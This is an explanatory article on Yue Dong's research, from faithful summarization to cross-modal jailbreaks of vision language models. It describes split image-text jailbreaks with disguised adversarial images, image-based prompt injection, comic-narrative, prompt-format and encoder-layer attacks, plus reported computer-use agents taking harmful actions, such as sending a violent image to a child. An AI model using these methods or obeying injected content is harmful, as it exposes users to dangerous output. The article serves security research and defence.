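# Yue Dong on cross-modal jailbreaks and the safety of multimodal language models

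## Yue Dong's career and her research on faithful summaries

Yue Dong is a computer scientist at the University of California, Riverside (UCR). She works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Her doctoral research was on programs that summarize documents and the unsupported statements in their summaries. Since 2023 she has also worked on safety, mainly that of vision language models, which take both images and text as input and answer in text. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, largely with written examples. With her doctoral student Erfan Shayegani, her UCR colleague Nael Abu-Ghazaleh and others, Dong has argued that the models do not reliably refuse when part of a dangerous request is an image. *AI consortium names UCR doctoral student as a 'rising star'* (Danelski, 2026) describes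 a case in which the harmful content is in the image and the text is benign.

That weakness matters more now that models operate computers. A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, picks an action such as a click or a typed command, then takes another screenshot, so it gets much of its information from images. Shayegani, Dong, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues at Microsoft and NVIDIA tested ten agents and models on 90 tasks with some hidden danger, contradiction or ambiguity. Danelski (2026) reports in *Blind Ambition* that, on average, the agents tended towards undesirable and potentially harmful actions 80% of the time and did damage 41% of the time. One agent, told to send an image file to a child, sent it even though the picture was violent.

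On her website, Dong lists clinical medicine at Xi'an Jiaotong University (2009), bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics from the University of Ottawa (2016), and a doctorate in computer science from McGill University and Mila, the Montreal AI institute (2022). Jackie Cheung supervised her doctorate and co-authored most of her papers from those years. She also interned at Google, Microsoft, the research institute AI2 and Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. UCR hired her in the fall of 2022 (Ghori, 2022, *Meet UCR's new faculty members*). She is still an assistant professor there and leads its natural language processing group.

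### How summarizers came to add things

Dong's early work was on extractive summarizers, which select sentences from a document and join them together. In *BanditSum*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018) trained a network to choose sentences by trial and error, with ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE, the field's standard score, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary. An extractive system can miss the point of an article, but every sentence in its output comes from the article. An abstractive summarizer writes new sentences, which can be shorter and read better, but its design doesn't restrict them to what the source contains.

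The training data made the problem worse. Much of the research used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a BBC journalist. The journalists often included facts they knew that were not in the article. When Cao, Dong and Cheung sorted the training portion, about 150,000 summaries contained a name, place, date or number absent from the article, and about 50,000 did not. Standard training pushes a model to reproduce the human summaries word by word, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add details from outside the article, whether or not they are correct.

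Researchers call the result hallucination, meaning content that a reader could not infer from the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues found that one abstractive system hallucinated in 64.1% of its XSum summaries. Falke and colleagues found a share of 25% across three other systems, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). The survey also warns that a summary full of hallucinated content can still get a high score on ROUGE, the usual metric.

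Faithfulness, which is agreement with the source document, is easily confused with factuality, which is agreement with the world. Suppose an article reports that the mayor of Lyon opened a library on Tuesday. A summary that mentions "the French city of Lyon" is factual but, strictly speaking, unfaithful, because the article never names the country. A summary that mentions "Lyon's first library" is both unfaithful and false. If the reporter got the day wrong, a summary that repeats "Tuesday" is faithful but not factual.

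In 2020, Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers did not agree on which standard a summarizer should meet. They accepted hallucinations that were true and improved the summary. Dong took a stricter view in her two papers that year, both of which describe correctors, programs that revise a finished summary to match its source.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization*, built SpanFact, which borrows from question answering. It blanks out the entities in a draft summary (names, places, dates and numbers), one at a time or all together, and fills each blank with text from the source, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. SpanFact raised measures of factual consistency on several datasets with little loss of ROUGE. The other corrector, from Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization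 Models*, rewrites the whole summary. The researchers trained it on human summaries to which they had added errors, and it beat earlier models on factual consistency for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They also found that training on artificial errors carried over poorly to correcting the errors summarizers actually make.

A corrector that rewrites text can in principle fix more kinds of mistakes than one that only swaps entities, but it did not do better in human evaluation, according to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey by outside researchers. SpanFact fills blanks only with words from the source, so it cannot restore a true detail missing from the source once it has blanked it out.

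### Separating true additions from false ones

In their next paper, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, presented at the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) asked whether all these additions should be removed. They took 800 summaries of XSum articles written by BART, a leading model of the time. Two of the researchers and three graduate students checked each of the 2,838 entities in the summaries against the article and, if the article didn't cover it, against Wikipedia or a web search. They found 441 true additions and 421 false ones, counting as false any that nobody could confirm or refute. The researchers set aside another 55 entities that garbled something in the article.

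One of the true additions came in a summary about the European migrant crisis. The article used only the name "Mr Juncker", but BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

The detector that Cao and colleagues built, EntFA, rests on two probabilities for each entity. The prior is the probability that a language model gives the entity when it has the rest of the summary and no access to the article. The posterior is the probability from a second model that has both the rest of the summary and the article. With $e$ for the entity, $c$ for the surrounding summary and $S$ for the source document:

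$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P_{\text{MLM}}(e \mid c) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P_{\text{CMLM}}(e \mid c, S)$$

MLM stands for masked language model, a model that fills in blanks. The second model, CMLM, is a conditional masked language model, which the researchers trained on articles paired with summaries in which they had blanked out one entity. When an entity has several word parts, the method multiplies their probabilities.

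The idea is that the article should make a true addition more likely even when it does not state it. In one of the paper's examples, a summary places an abandoned chameleon in a Cardiff park. The article names only Marl Park and RSPCA Cymru, the Welsh arm of an animal charity, but those names make Cardiff likely for a model trained on enough Welsh news. In another example, a summary places the 2014 Sydney siege at "the Waverley cafe", and nothing in the article suggests that name. The averages support this idea. Entities that the article supported had a mean posterior of 0.763, compared with 0.599 for true additions and 0.133 for false ones.

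EntFA describes each entity by its prior, its posterior and whether it appears in the article. It then finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and gives the entity the label most of them have. One such classifier labels entities as hallucinated or not, and another labels them as factual or not.

EntFA correctly classified the factuality of 90.95% of the test entities, compared with 81.25% for a rule that treats every entity missing from the article as false and 84.54% for an earlier method that also compares the two probabilities. In detecting whether an entity was hallucinated at all, EntFA's 93.09% was barely better than the 92.93% from checking whether the word appears in the article. Removing the posterior lowered the factuality F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, from 81.82 to 70.30, while removing the prior lowered it by less than two points.

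These accuracies overstate how well the detector works, because two thirds of the entities were not in doubt to begin with. When the authors had it sort entities three ways, it caught only 56% of the false additions, and about four in ten of the entities it marked as true additions were something else. They also compared its scores for whole summaries with human judgments of factuality. The correlation was weak, at 0.183 on one benchmark and 0.268 on another, although they call it strong in the abstract. Every other automatic measure in the comparison did worse.

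The posterior also depends on the conditional model's training data, which limits the detector. When Cao and colleagues trained a second version of the model on CNN and Daily Mail articles, many true additions that had scored high under the XSum version scored low. Much of the relevant knowledge therefore came from the BBC training set. For this detector, "factual" means something close to "plausible given the news the model trained on", so the detector is likely to reject a true detail that is new or obscure.

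Dong and her coauthors then used EntFA to train a summarizer. They ran it on the human-written summaries in XSum and marked every entity it classified as false. The summarizer received a penalty for reproducing those entities and an ordinary reward for everything else, so it could learn from a flawed summary without copying its false entities. The table compares this method with standard training and with loss truncation, which drops training examples likely to be noisy. FEQA, based on questions and answers, and DAE, based on grammatical relations, are independent automatic measures of faithfulness.

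| Training method | ROUGE-1 | FEQA | DAE | Entities that EntFA rates factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.1 | 25.9 | 34.6 | 82.8% |
| Loss truncation (stronger setting) | 42.7 | 26.7 | 38.8 | 84.1% |
| EntFA reward, lighter penalty | 44.6 | 26.5 | 37.3 | 90.1% |
| EntFA reward, heavier penalty | 43.0 | 27.3 | 40.8 | 92.5% |

The EntFA scores in the last column look best, but they are the weakest evidence because the model was trained to satisfy EntFA. The independent columns show a real gain over standard training and a small one over loss truncation. The summaries were also about as free in their wording as before, so the improvement did not come from copying more of the article. But FEQA and DAE measure agreement with the source, so they cannot confirm that the model kept its true additions while dropping the false ones. The only evidence for that claim is the detector's own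 count.

The experiments also showed that, with training sets of the same size, models trained on noisier summaries scored higher on ROUGE but produced fewer factual entities. A team that optimized only for ROUGE, the standard score, could therefore make its summaries less factually accurate while its score improved.

If the additions come from journalists' background knowledge, a model might do better with an explicit source of that knowledge. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) linked entities in the articles and summaries to an external knowledge base. They found that many of the unfaithful but true entities could be traced through it to entities in the article. Using those connections made summaries more factual without making them more extractive. Using a knowledge base also answers part of the objection to EntFA, because a person can check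 an entry in it, unlike a high probability.

### Causes inside the model, and the cost of compressed memory

Dong later turned for a time from summaries to how language models come to state falsehoods. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), including Cheung and Dong, gave Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J queries that name a subject and a relation, such as a country and its capital. They traced wrong answers back through the models' layers and found two separate causes.

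The first is in the lower layers, where MLPs add stored information about the subject as the model processes its name. Sometimes they add too little, and the later layers lack the correct information. The second is higher up, in the attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Here the model has the relevant attributes of the subject, but the heads select the wrong one. The difference matters for repair because improving the attention heads cannot recover a fact that the lower layers never supplied. The team's remedy restores the faulty stage of recall and outperformed the methods they compared it with.

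The most recent paper in this line, *Anchoring the Cache* (Fu, Luo and colleagues, ACL 2026), with Dong as last author, returns to summaries, now of long documents. As a language model processes a text, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each word part so that it does not have to compute them again. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of memory. Compression methods shrink it by discarding entries, and Dong has co-authored several, including PyramidKV. The paper reports that aggressive compression raised hallucination scores to as much as 3.36 times their level without compression.

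Some attention heads specialize in retrieving information from the source, and as the summary grows, their cache fills with entries for the model's own output. Their remedy, HalluKV, removes some of those entries while the model is writing, which keeps the heads' attention on what is left of the document. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, it cut hallucination by up to 5.48 points on average. One of these results is a ratio and the other a difference in points, so we can't work out from them how much of the damage HalluKV undoes. Both are also best or worst cases. The finding is still a practical warning, because compression is attractive for long documents, which are the ones people least want to check by hand.

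### From summaries to safety

The titles of Dong's talks show roughly when her research changed direction. In early 2021 she was giving a talk called "Robust and Trustworthy NLP Through The Lens of Text Summarization" at universities from Montreal to Singapore. By August 2023 the title was "Safeguarding the Potential in Large Language Models", according to her *Invited talks* list. Shayegani had joined her group that summer, supervised jointly by Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, who works on computer security.

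Dong continued to work on faithful summaries. The UCR NLP Lab treats factual output and harmless output as two parts of one aim, trustworthiness. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) connected summarization with safety in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, finding that models will often summarize harmful documents they refuse to translate. In October 2023, Dong presented both lines of work to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. She wrote in her slides, *BENGAL Proposers' Day Lightning Talk* (Dong, 2023), that safety patches on language models are effective, "But only to the text modality". A modality is a kind of input, such as text, image or sound.

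The modality should make a difference because a picture's content reaches the language model without ever being put into words. In the common design of a vision language model, an image encoder first turns the picture into embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text or images. A projection layer, usually a small component, then converts these into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the embeddings of the user's text and writes its answer. All inputs thus end up in what Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, call "the language space".

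Safety training comes after the main training and teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It usually takes two forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first build a model of human preferences from people's choices between answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Either way, the model learns from the examples its developers chose, and if those are all text, its behaviour on images depends on how well the training generalises to them.

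A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what it was trained to refuse. A cross-modal attack is a jailbreak that works through a combination of modalities, such as an image with text. Researchers measure jailbreaks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield an answer judged harmful. The judge may be a person, another language model or a search for phrases of refusal, and a strict judge and a lenient one can give quite different rates for the same answers. Comparing rates between two studies is therefore risky unless they used the same requests and the same judge.

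## The Jailbreak in Pieces study of requests split between image and text

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) got vision language models to answer dangerous requests by splitting each request between text and an image. The text asked a general question about the subject of the image without naming it, and the image supplied that subject, such as a weapon or a drug. The researchers also disguised the image to look harmless, so a person checking the two halves would probably have passed both.

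The disguise works because the language model receives only the picture's embedding. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same embedding, so the language model cannot tell them apart. In a harmless demonstration, the researchers made an image that a model described as a man riding a bicycle, although a person would not see that in it.

To make such an image, an attacker needs a copy of the image encoder but no access to the language model. Encoders are often public, and developers commonly build a vision language model around one, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and leave it unchanged while they train the other parts. Other groups also attacked models through images in 2023, but their methods required access to the inner workings of the entire model, which companies keep secret for their commercial products. With the split attack, an attacker could also reuse one image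 with many questions, or one question with many images.

An attacker still has to know or guess which encoder a product uses. Shayegani and colleagues measured jailbreaks only on open models, so they could only infer the danger to closed products.

### Results on two open models

The two models were LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers chose eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits, including violence, self-harm and harassment. For each category they made eight images and wrote two general questions, then gave each model every combination 25 times. This produced 6,400 queries from only 64 images and 16 questions.

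Each image imitated one of four targets. A text target was the embedding of written words for the harmful subject. The other three were embeddings of pictures, which showed the words, the thing itself, or both. These are the average attack success rates across the eight categories:

| Target the image imitated | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of the words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
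| Picture of the thing | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

For image targets, the rates on LLaVA ranged from 71% in one self-harm test to 98% in one hateful-content test. The researchers also tried requests about drugs and weapons adapted from AdvBench, an existing collection of harmful instructions. The rates for these requests were 77% to 98% on LLaVA and 49% to 82% on the other model.

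Three raters judged the answers and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They counted an answer as a success if it gave what the question asked for, even with a warning attached, and as a failure if it only described the object or its dangers. The paper's main text describes the raters as three volunteers who did not see the inputs, but according to an appendix, the authors did all the labelling themselves because so much of the material was toxic. Authors might mark their own attack generously, but that could hardly explain the gap between 1% and 60%.

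A more serious gap is the missing baseline. The researchers started from the observation that language models refuse such requests in text, but they give no success rates for the same requests typed out in full or for the undisguised pictures. The split requests usually worked, but we can't tell how much of that came from the image and how much from weak safety training in these two models.

In some of the paper's examples, a model that had answered one split request went on to answer harmful follow-up questions in plain text. The researchers think the earlier exchange had "contaminated" the model's context. They did not count how often this happened.

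### Why text targets failed

The near-total failure of text targets is surprising at first, because OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on captioned pictures so that matching pairs would have similar embeddings. An image that imitates the word "bicycle" ought to work about as well as one that imitates a photograph of a bicycle.

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space they are meant to share, a separation called the modality gap. The gap can survive training because a picture only has to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which can be true even if every caption is some distance from every picture. Shayegani and colleagues conjecture that an image made to match a text target ends up far from real images in that space. The language model was not trained on such embeddings, so it interprets them poorly.

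They did not test this explanation experimentally, though it fits the numbers. The text-target images were also artificial and came with the same kind of question, yet they almost never worked. This suggests that strange pixels alone were not enough to break the models' refusals, and that the image had to convey a subject. Safety training should not get credit for the 0.7% success rate either, because a model that cannot tell what an image shows cannot give a harmful answer about it.

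The same caution applies to LLaMA-Adapter V2, whose lower rates may not reflect better safety. Shayegani and colleagues point out that this model understands images much less well than LLaVA. Its developers trained it on fewer captioned images and skipped a stage that matches images with text. In related tests, the researchers saw it answer the text without using the image, or describe the image without answering the question. Better vision could make such a model more vulnerable even if its safety training stayed the same.

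Those related tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions or content into material that the model reads for someone else. An innocent user asked for something ordinary, such as a cover letter, while a disguised image from a third party steered the answer. The attacker's content appeared in the answer 75% to 81% of the time on LLaVA, depending on the kind of target, and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the second model's weaker ability to follow instructions, so here too the more capable model was easier to exploit. Images that carried a direct command worked far less often, at most 21% of the time under normal conditions. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to describe images and to follow instructions only from text.

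### Aligning the whole model

In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024) concluded that developers must consider alignment, the training that keeps a model's behaviour within intended limits, for the full model and not just for text. In the slides for their conference talk, they wrote that safety alignment needs to be "Cross-Modal".

The researchers doubted that adding separate safety training for images to that for text would be enough, since an attacker might still find combinations in which each part is acceptable on its own. A picture of a grenade is acceptable in a history lesson, and so is a question about how an object was made. Training that considers the picture and the question separately has to allow both or block many legitimate requests.

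The other route is to train the model on images and text together. This addresses the right problem, but the researchers warned that there are so many possible inputs that attackers may keep finding some that the training missed. They did not choose between the two routes, and some of them later reused this attack set to test a defence that trains on text alone.

A defence may not always need to examine the image and text together. The disguised image fools people and filters that inspect the picture, but its embedding nearly matches the embedding of the forbidden subject, so a filter that checks embeddings might detect that subject. The filter would still have to classify the subject as harmful or harmless, which often depends on the accompanying question.

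### Publication and the university's announcement

"Jailbreak in Pieces" won the best paper award at the SoCal NLP Symposium, a regional meeting held at UCLA in November 2023. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it for 2024 as a spotlight paper, a distinction given to about 5% of the 7,262 submissions.

When the university announced the result, Dong defended publishing a working attack, saying that she and her colleagues were "acting as attackers to ring the bell" so that other computer scientists could respond (Danelski, 2024, *UCR outs security flaw in AI query models*). This is the usual argument for disclosure in computer security. It is strongest where a company runs the model and can update it, but people who have already downloaded an open model may keep using the vulnerable version.

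The announcement makes the finding sound broader than it was. It names ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products that vision language models work with, and describes the attack as getting past the safeguards of "generative AI models like ChatGPT". Shayegani and colleagues measured success rates only on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. They also tried Bard and Microsoft's Bing, but with instructions written openly in an image, such as to talk like a pirate. Both products followed the instructions, which the paper presents as an example without a success rate. The paper mentions GPT-4, then the most advanced model behind ChatGPT, as one of several models that take images, but reports no attack on it.

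Dong also told the university that a jailbroken model's answers were detailed enough to help someone build a bomb successfully. The study does not show that the instructions would work. Its raters judged whether an answer was harmful and did what the question asked, but nobody checked whether the instructions were correct.

### Image-based jailbreaks in 2025 and 2026

Two years after the study, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025), of the data company Appen, wrote that people often assume vision language models inherit the safeguards developed for text, but that it was still unclear whether these extend to images. Tests since then show large differences between developers.

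In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three collections of jailbreaks that combine images with text. They also used 167 requests in which the image and the text are each harmless but together invite an unsafe answer. These requests come closest to the idea of *Jailbreak in Pieces*, although they contain no disguised images. An automatic judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

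| Model | Safe answers to jailbreaks with images | Safe answers when image and text are each harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 78.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.3% | 87.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 58.7% | 94.6% |

Splitting a request between an image and a text is therefore no longer enough alone to get past most of these models, but deliberate jailbreaks still worked often on four of the five. Images were not clearly the weak point, since the same models gave safe answers to only 31% to 54% of text-only jailbreaks, though the attacks were different and the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues used ready-made attacks and left out those that build an image by repeatedly querying the model under test, because these take too long and give unstable results. Their figures may therefore overstate how safe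 the models are against a patient attacker.

OpenAI publishes its own image tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. These tests use disallowed requests that combine text and images, in categories such as hate and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant responded safely 96.9% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the category. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 97.5% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a general improvement on Sol's results in the company's next flagship. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks separately, so these scores mostly show that adding an image to a forbidden request does not stop its models from refusing.

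Models are more likely to comply when the request is disguised as a story. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) introduces ComicJailbreak, a test that places a request inside a three-panel comic and has the model continue the story. The test used 200 harmful requests on 20 models, six commercial and 14 open. At least one comic version succeeded for 90% to 92% of requests on three Gemini models, 18.5% to 39% on three GPT-5 models, and more than 85% on most of the open models. The same requests as plain text succeeded 14.5% to 29% of the time on the Gemini models and less than 9% on the GPT-5 models.

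That comparison favours the comics, because most requests had several comic versions but only one plain-text version. Even so, the most effective single type of comic succeeded at least 75% of the time on each Gemini model. More importantly, when Tan and colleagues told the same stories in words alone, the text versions produced much of the same effect and on some models matched or exceeded the comics. Most of the weakness therefore lies in how models respond to stories and role-play, and the pictures add to it only in some models. Pasting the written request onto an unrelated image rarely worked.

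Tan and colleagues also tried existing defences. Two sharply cut the success of the comics on many models, but on five open models they raised refusals of harmless requests by more than 80 percentage points. The researchers then compared automatic judges with human annotators. Among 1,435 answers to harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the judges flagged 352 as harmful and the annotators 45. The judges did better on harmful requests, which determine attack success rates, but still missed about 18% of the harmful answers. When automatic judges score a test, differences of a few points between models may mean little.

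Researchers have continued to work on disguised images like those Shayegani and colleagues made. Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia at Florida International University developed another way to alter an image slightly so that it weakens a model's safeguards. The university reports that such images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers (FIU, 2026). The tests used BLIP-2, an open research model from 2023, so they provide little evidence about the leading commercial systems. The researchers are mainly concerned about small or lightly protected models, such as those a small business might run.

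Prompt injection is now a practical concern for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for it. Attackers who had 15 attempts to plant instructions succeeded 24.4% of the time when its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 was working through the screen, compared with 0.2% when it was writing code. These attacks can use ordinary text on a web page, so the gap does not measure the effect of disguised images. Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, was much harder to mislead, with an attack success rate of 1.0% across all settings.

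## The survey of attacks and the argument that safety training covers too little

In October 2023, a few months after "Jailbreak in Pieces", its three authors and three other UCR researchers surveyed the fast-growing literature on attacks. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) mainly covers work from that year, much of it on chatbots that had already had safety training. It also collects explanations for why the attacks work. One of them, that safety training covers too few of the inputs a model can receive, recurs in the group's later papers.

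### A classification of attacks

The survey classifies attacks by five features. In one of its opening examples, Bob uses a shopping assistant built into his browser. Charlie, a dishonest seller, hides text or an image on a product page to make the assistant more likely to recommend the product. The survey does not classify this example, but the example fits its scheme as follows.

| Feature | Main options | The shopping assistant |
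|---|---|---|
| Type of system | A text-only model, a model that takes several modalities, or a larger system built around a model | A model built into a browser, which may also take images |
| Where the hostile input enters | During use, through the prompt or retrieved material, or during training, through poisoned data | During use, through the seller's page |
| Attacker's access | White box (full access), black box (use only) or grey box (partial access) | Probably black box, since Charlie can try the assistant but not inspect its model |
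| Type of attack | Prompt injection, context contamination or manipulation of added components | Context contamination |
| Goal | Control the output, break the model's alignment or degrade its performance | Control the output |

The survey uses "prompt injection" more narrowly than many writers do, to mean attacks that directly produce an output the attacker has chosen, whereas context contamination only makes the desired output more likely later.

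An attacker's method depends largely on how much access they have to the model. With full access, they can calculate how each small change to the input would shift the output. Otherwise, they have to build a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it also fools the target. "Jailbreak in Pieces" needed access only to the image encoder, which makes it a grey-box attack.

The classification is useful because a defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the model can block the attack by refusing. But Bob's request is harmless, so his assistant needs to answer him while treating the page it is reading as untrusted. Training it to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to do this.

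### Causes and defences

The survey discusses five possible reasons why the attacks work in the chapter before its conclusion. Neural networks in general learn some patterns that predict well but are brittle and meaningless to people, so a tiny change in the input can alter the result. Training also includes too few hostile or unusual examples, and filters that look for harmful meaning become less sensitive in long texts.

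The other two causes suggest that no defence will be complete. Wolf and colleagues proved, in a theoretical model of alignment, that if training leaves even a small probability of a harmful behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. Such a prompt may still be hard to find. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a filter can pass a series of acceptable answers that a person then combines into something forbidden.

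The survey arranges defences from "casual" ones, which only try to recognize hostile inputs, to systematic ones, which make the model itself more resistant. Filters are common, but they miss subtle attacks and block some harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues built one that deletes parts of a prompt and checks each resulting version for harmful content. It must check more versions to catch longer hostile passages, which makes it more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

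Adversarial training is more systematic. Developers add hostile examples to the training data, paired with the answers they want. The authors describe it as effective but leave open whether it can protect a model from every kind of attack. They knew of no defence designed for models that take images as well as text, and could only suggest adapting existing ones. Some of the authors helped propose textual unlearning the following year.

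### The argument from narrow coverage

The survey grew into a three-hour tutorial at the ACL meeting in August 2024, where Dong was scheduled to present the introduction, the attacks on multimodal models and the conclusion. A diagram in the introductory slides of *Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding images expands the range of inputs a model accepts. Safety training uses only text and changes only the language model, so it does not cover some harmful inputs.

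The same argument applies within text. A model's main training includes a wide variety of writing, from which it learns to understand requests in many forms. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and they tend to resemble one another. The model can therefore understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it because the request is too unlike the safety examples.

If this is right, refusals should weaken when the form of an input changes, even if the request stays the same. Adding the missing form to safety training should strengthen refusals again. Three later studies by Dong's group provide evidence on these predictions.

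### Summaries and translations

In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (2023, published at ACL 2024), Fu, Li and colleagues examined whether a model's refusals depend on the task it is given. They collected 6,985 harmful texts by getting two open models to answer forbidden requests. They then gave Llama2 models eight ordinary tasks on these texts, including summarizing them, translating them into Chinese and labelling their sentiment. They counted how often a model did the task instead of refusing, identifying refusals by their standard phrases.

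The smaller Llama2 model summarized 34.4% of 1,000 long harmful texts from another collection and translated 7.7%. Google's Gemini summarized 28 of 100 texts and translated 4. Both models refused most requests for summaries, but they refused translations more often. These figures aren't attack success rates, because doing the task is sometimes the right response, such as when a content moderator needs a summary of a threatening message.

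The researchers blame safety training that concentrates on answering questions, while models also learn to summarize and translate from training meant to make them useful. This could explain the summaries, but not why translation was so well protected, since translating is not answering questions either. On another 1,000 texts chosen for variety, the model translated nearly the same share (10.1%) as it answered questions about (10.2%).

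The results on document length support the argument better. Safety training examples are usually short, and in most of the tasks the model was more willing to process the longest harmful texts than shorter ones. Fu and colleagues called for safety training on a wider range of tasks, but they did not test whether it would work.

### Encoder layers

An image encoder processes a picture through a series of layers, and a vision language model normally receives the embeddings from one layer near the end. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, found that using a different layer made three open models more likely to answer harmful written requests, even with harmless pictures. A developer might use an earlier layer to save computation, or combine several layers to improve performance. The language model can process these embeddings because they have the usual size, but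 it was not trained on any like them.

As a remedy, the researchers adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method minimizes the average of

$$\max\left(-K\hat{A},\; -\mathrm{clip}(K,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right), \qquad K=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid P(e_l),\, e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid P(e_l),\, e_T)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $e_T$ is the text's embeddings, and $P(e_l)$ is the picture's embeddings from layer $l$ after the projection layer. The ratio $K$ compares the answer's probability under the new and old versions of the model, and $\hat{A}$ measures how far the preference model's score for the answer exceeded the expected score. The clip removes the incentive to move $K$ far from 1, which keeps each update small. All of this is standard except $e_l$, which replaces the embeddings from the usual layer.

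Bachu and colleagues tested the remedy on one model, LLaVA-1.5. The table shows its average attack success rates before and after training.

| Source of the harmful requests | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K family, also used for training | 53.8% → 18.4% | 49.3% → 9.6% | 48.6% → 3.5% |
| AdvBench, with everyday photographs | 83.3% → 67.9% | 53.5% → 37.8% | 51.2% → 21.6% |
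| Ten requests adapted from AdvBench | 75.4% → 45.2% | 70.0% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 21.3% |

The paper reports an improvement of "up to 48%". Averaged over all the layers, attack success fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. The drop was largest for requests left out of training but from the same family as the training examples, which also fits the idea that safety training works best on requests similar to those it covers. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed, averaging 48.7% before and 48.2% after.

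The rates for early layers are probably too high, because these layers sometimes produced incoherent answers and the automatic judge could count an empty promise to help as harmful. A separate toxicity scorer also overstated the harm in some good answers. A refusal that repeated the request's wording scored 42, compared with 1.7 for a bare "I'm sorry".

The remedy also has to be applied one layer at a time. Bachu and colleagues left a version that covers all layers to future work, partly because they feared it would weaken the protection of each layer or make the model less useful.

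### Prompt formats

Before a conversation reaches a model, software adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's and show where an image belongs. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, found that three open vision language models refused less reliably when this format differed from the one in their training, even when the request was unchanged. Results were nearly identical whether the image showed firearms or flowers.

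The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. At each layer, they averaged it for 500 harmful requests and for 500 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction associated with refusal. Putting harmful requests in unusual formats shifted their activity the opposite way, towards that of the harmless ones. This suggests that the model no longer represented the request as something to refuse. But the researchers measured the shift only for requests that had got past the refusals, so the result does not show whether failed attempts shifted differently.

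Their remedy was adversarial training on 4,994 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, a fifth of which they kept for validation. They presented the requests in all eight formats under study and trained the model to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model could learn to refuse anything in an odd format. The researchers report that the training substantially reduced attack success and preserved the models' general abilities. They tested it on the kinds of format they had used in training, so it may not protect against others.

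Ordinary users usually cannot exploit either weakness, because the company running a chatbot controls both the prompt format and the encoder layer. People who run an open model themselves can change both, but retraining the model is more direct. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that a few hundred examples can be enough to undo its safety training altogether. The layer problem therefore mainly matters to developers, who might accidentally weaken a model's safety when they make it faster. Any user can exploit the difference between summaries and translations by typing a prompt.

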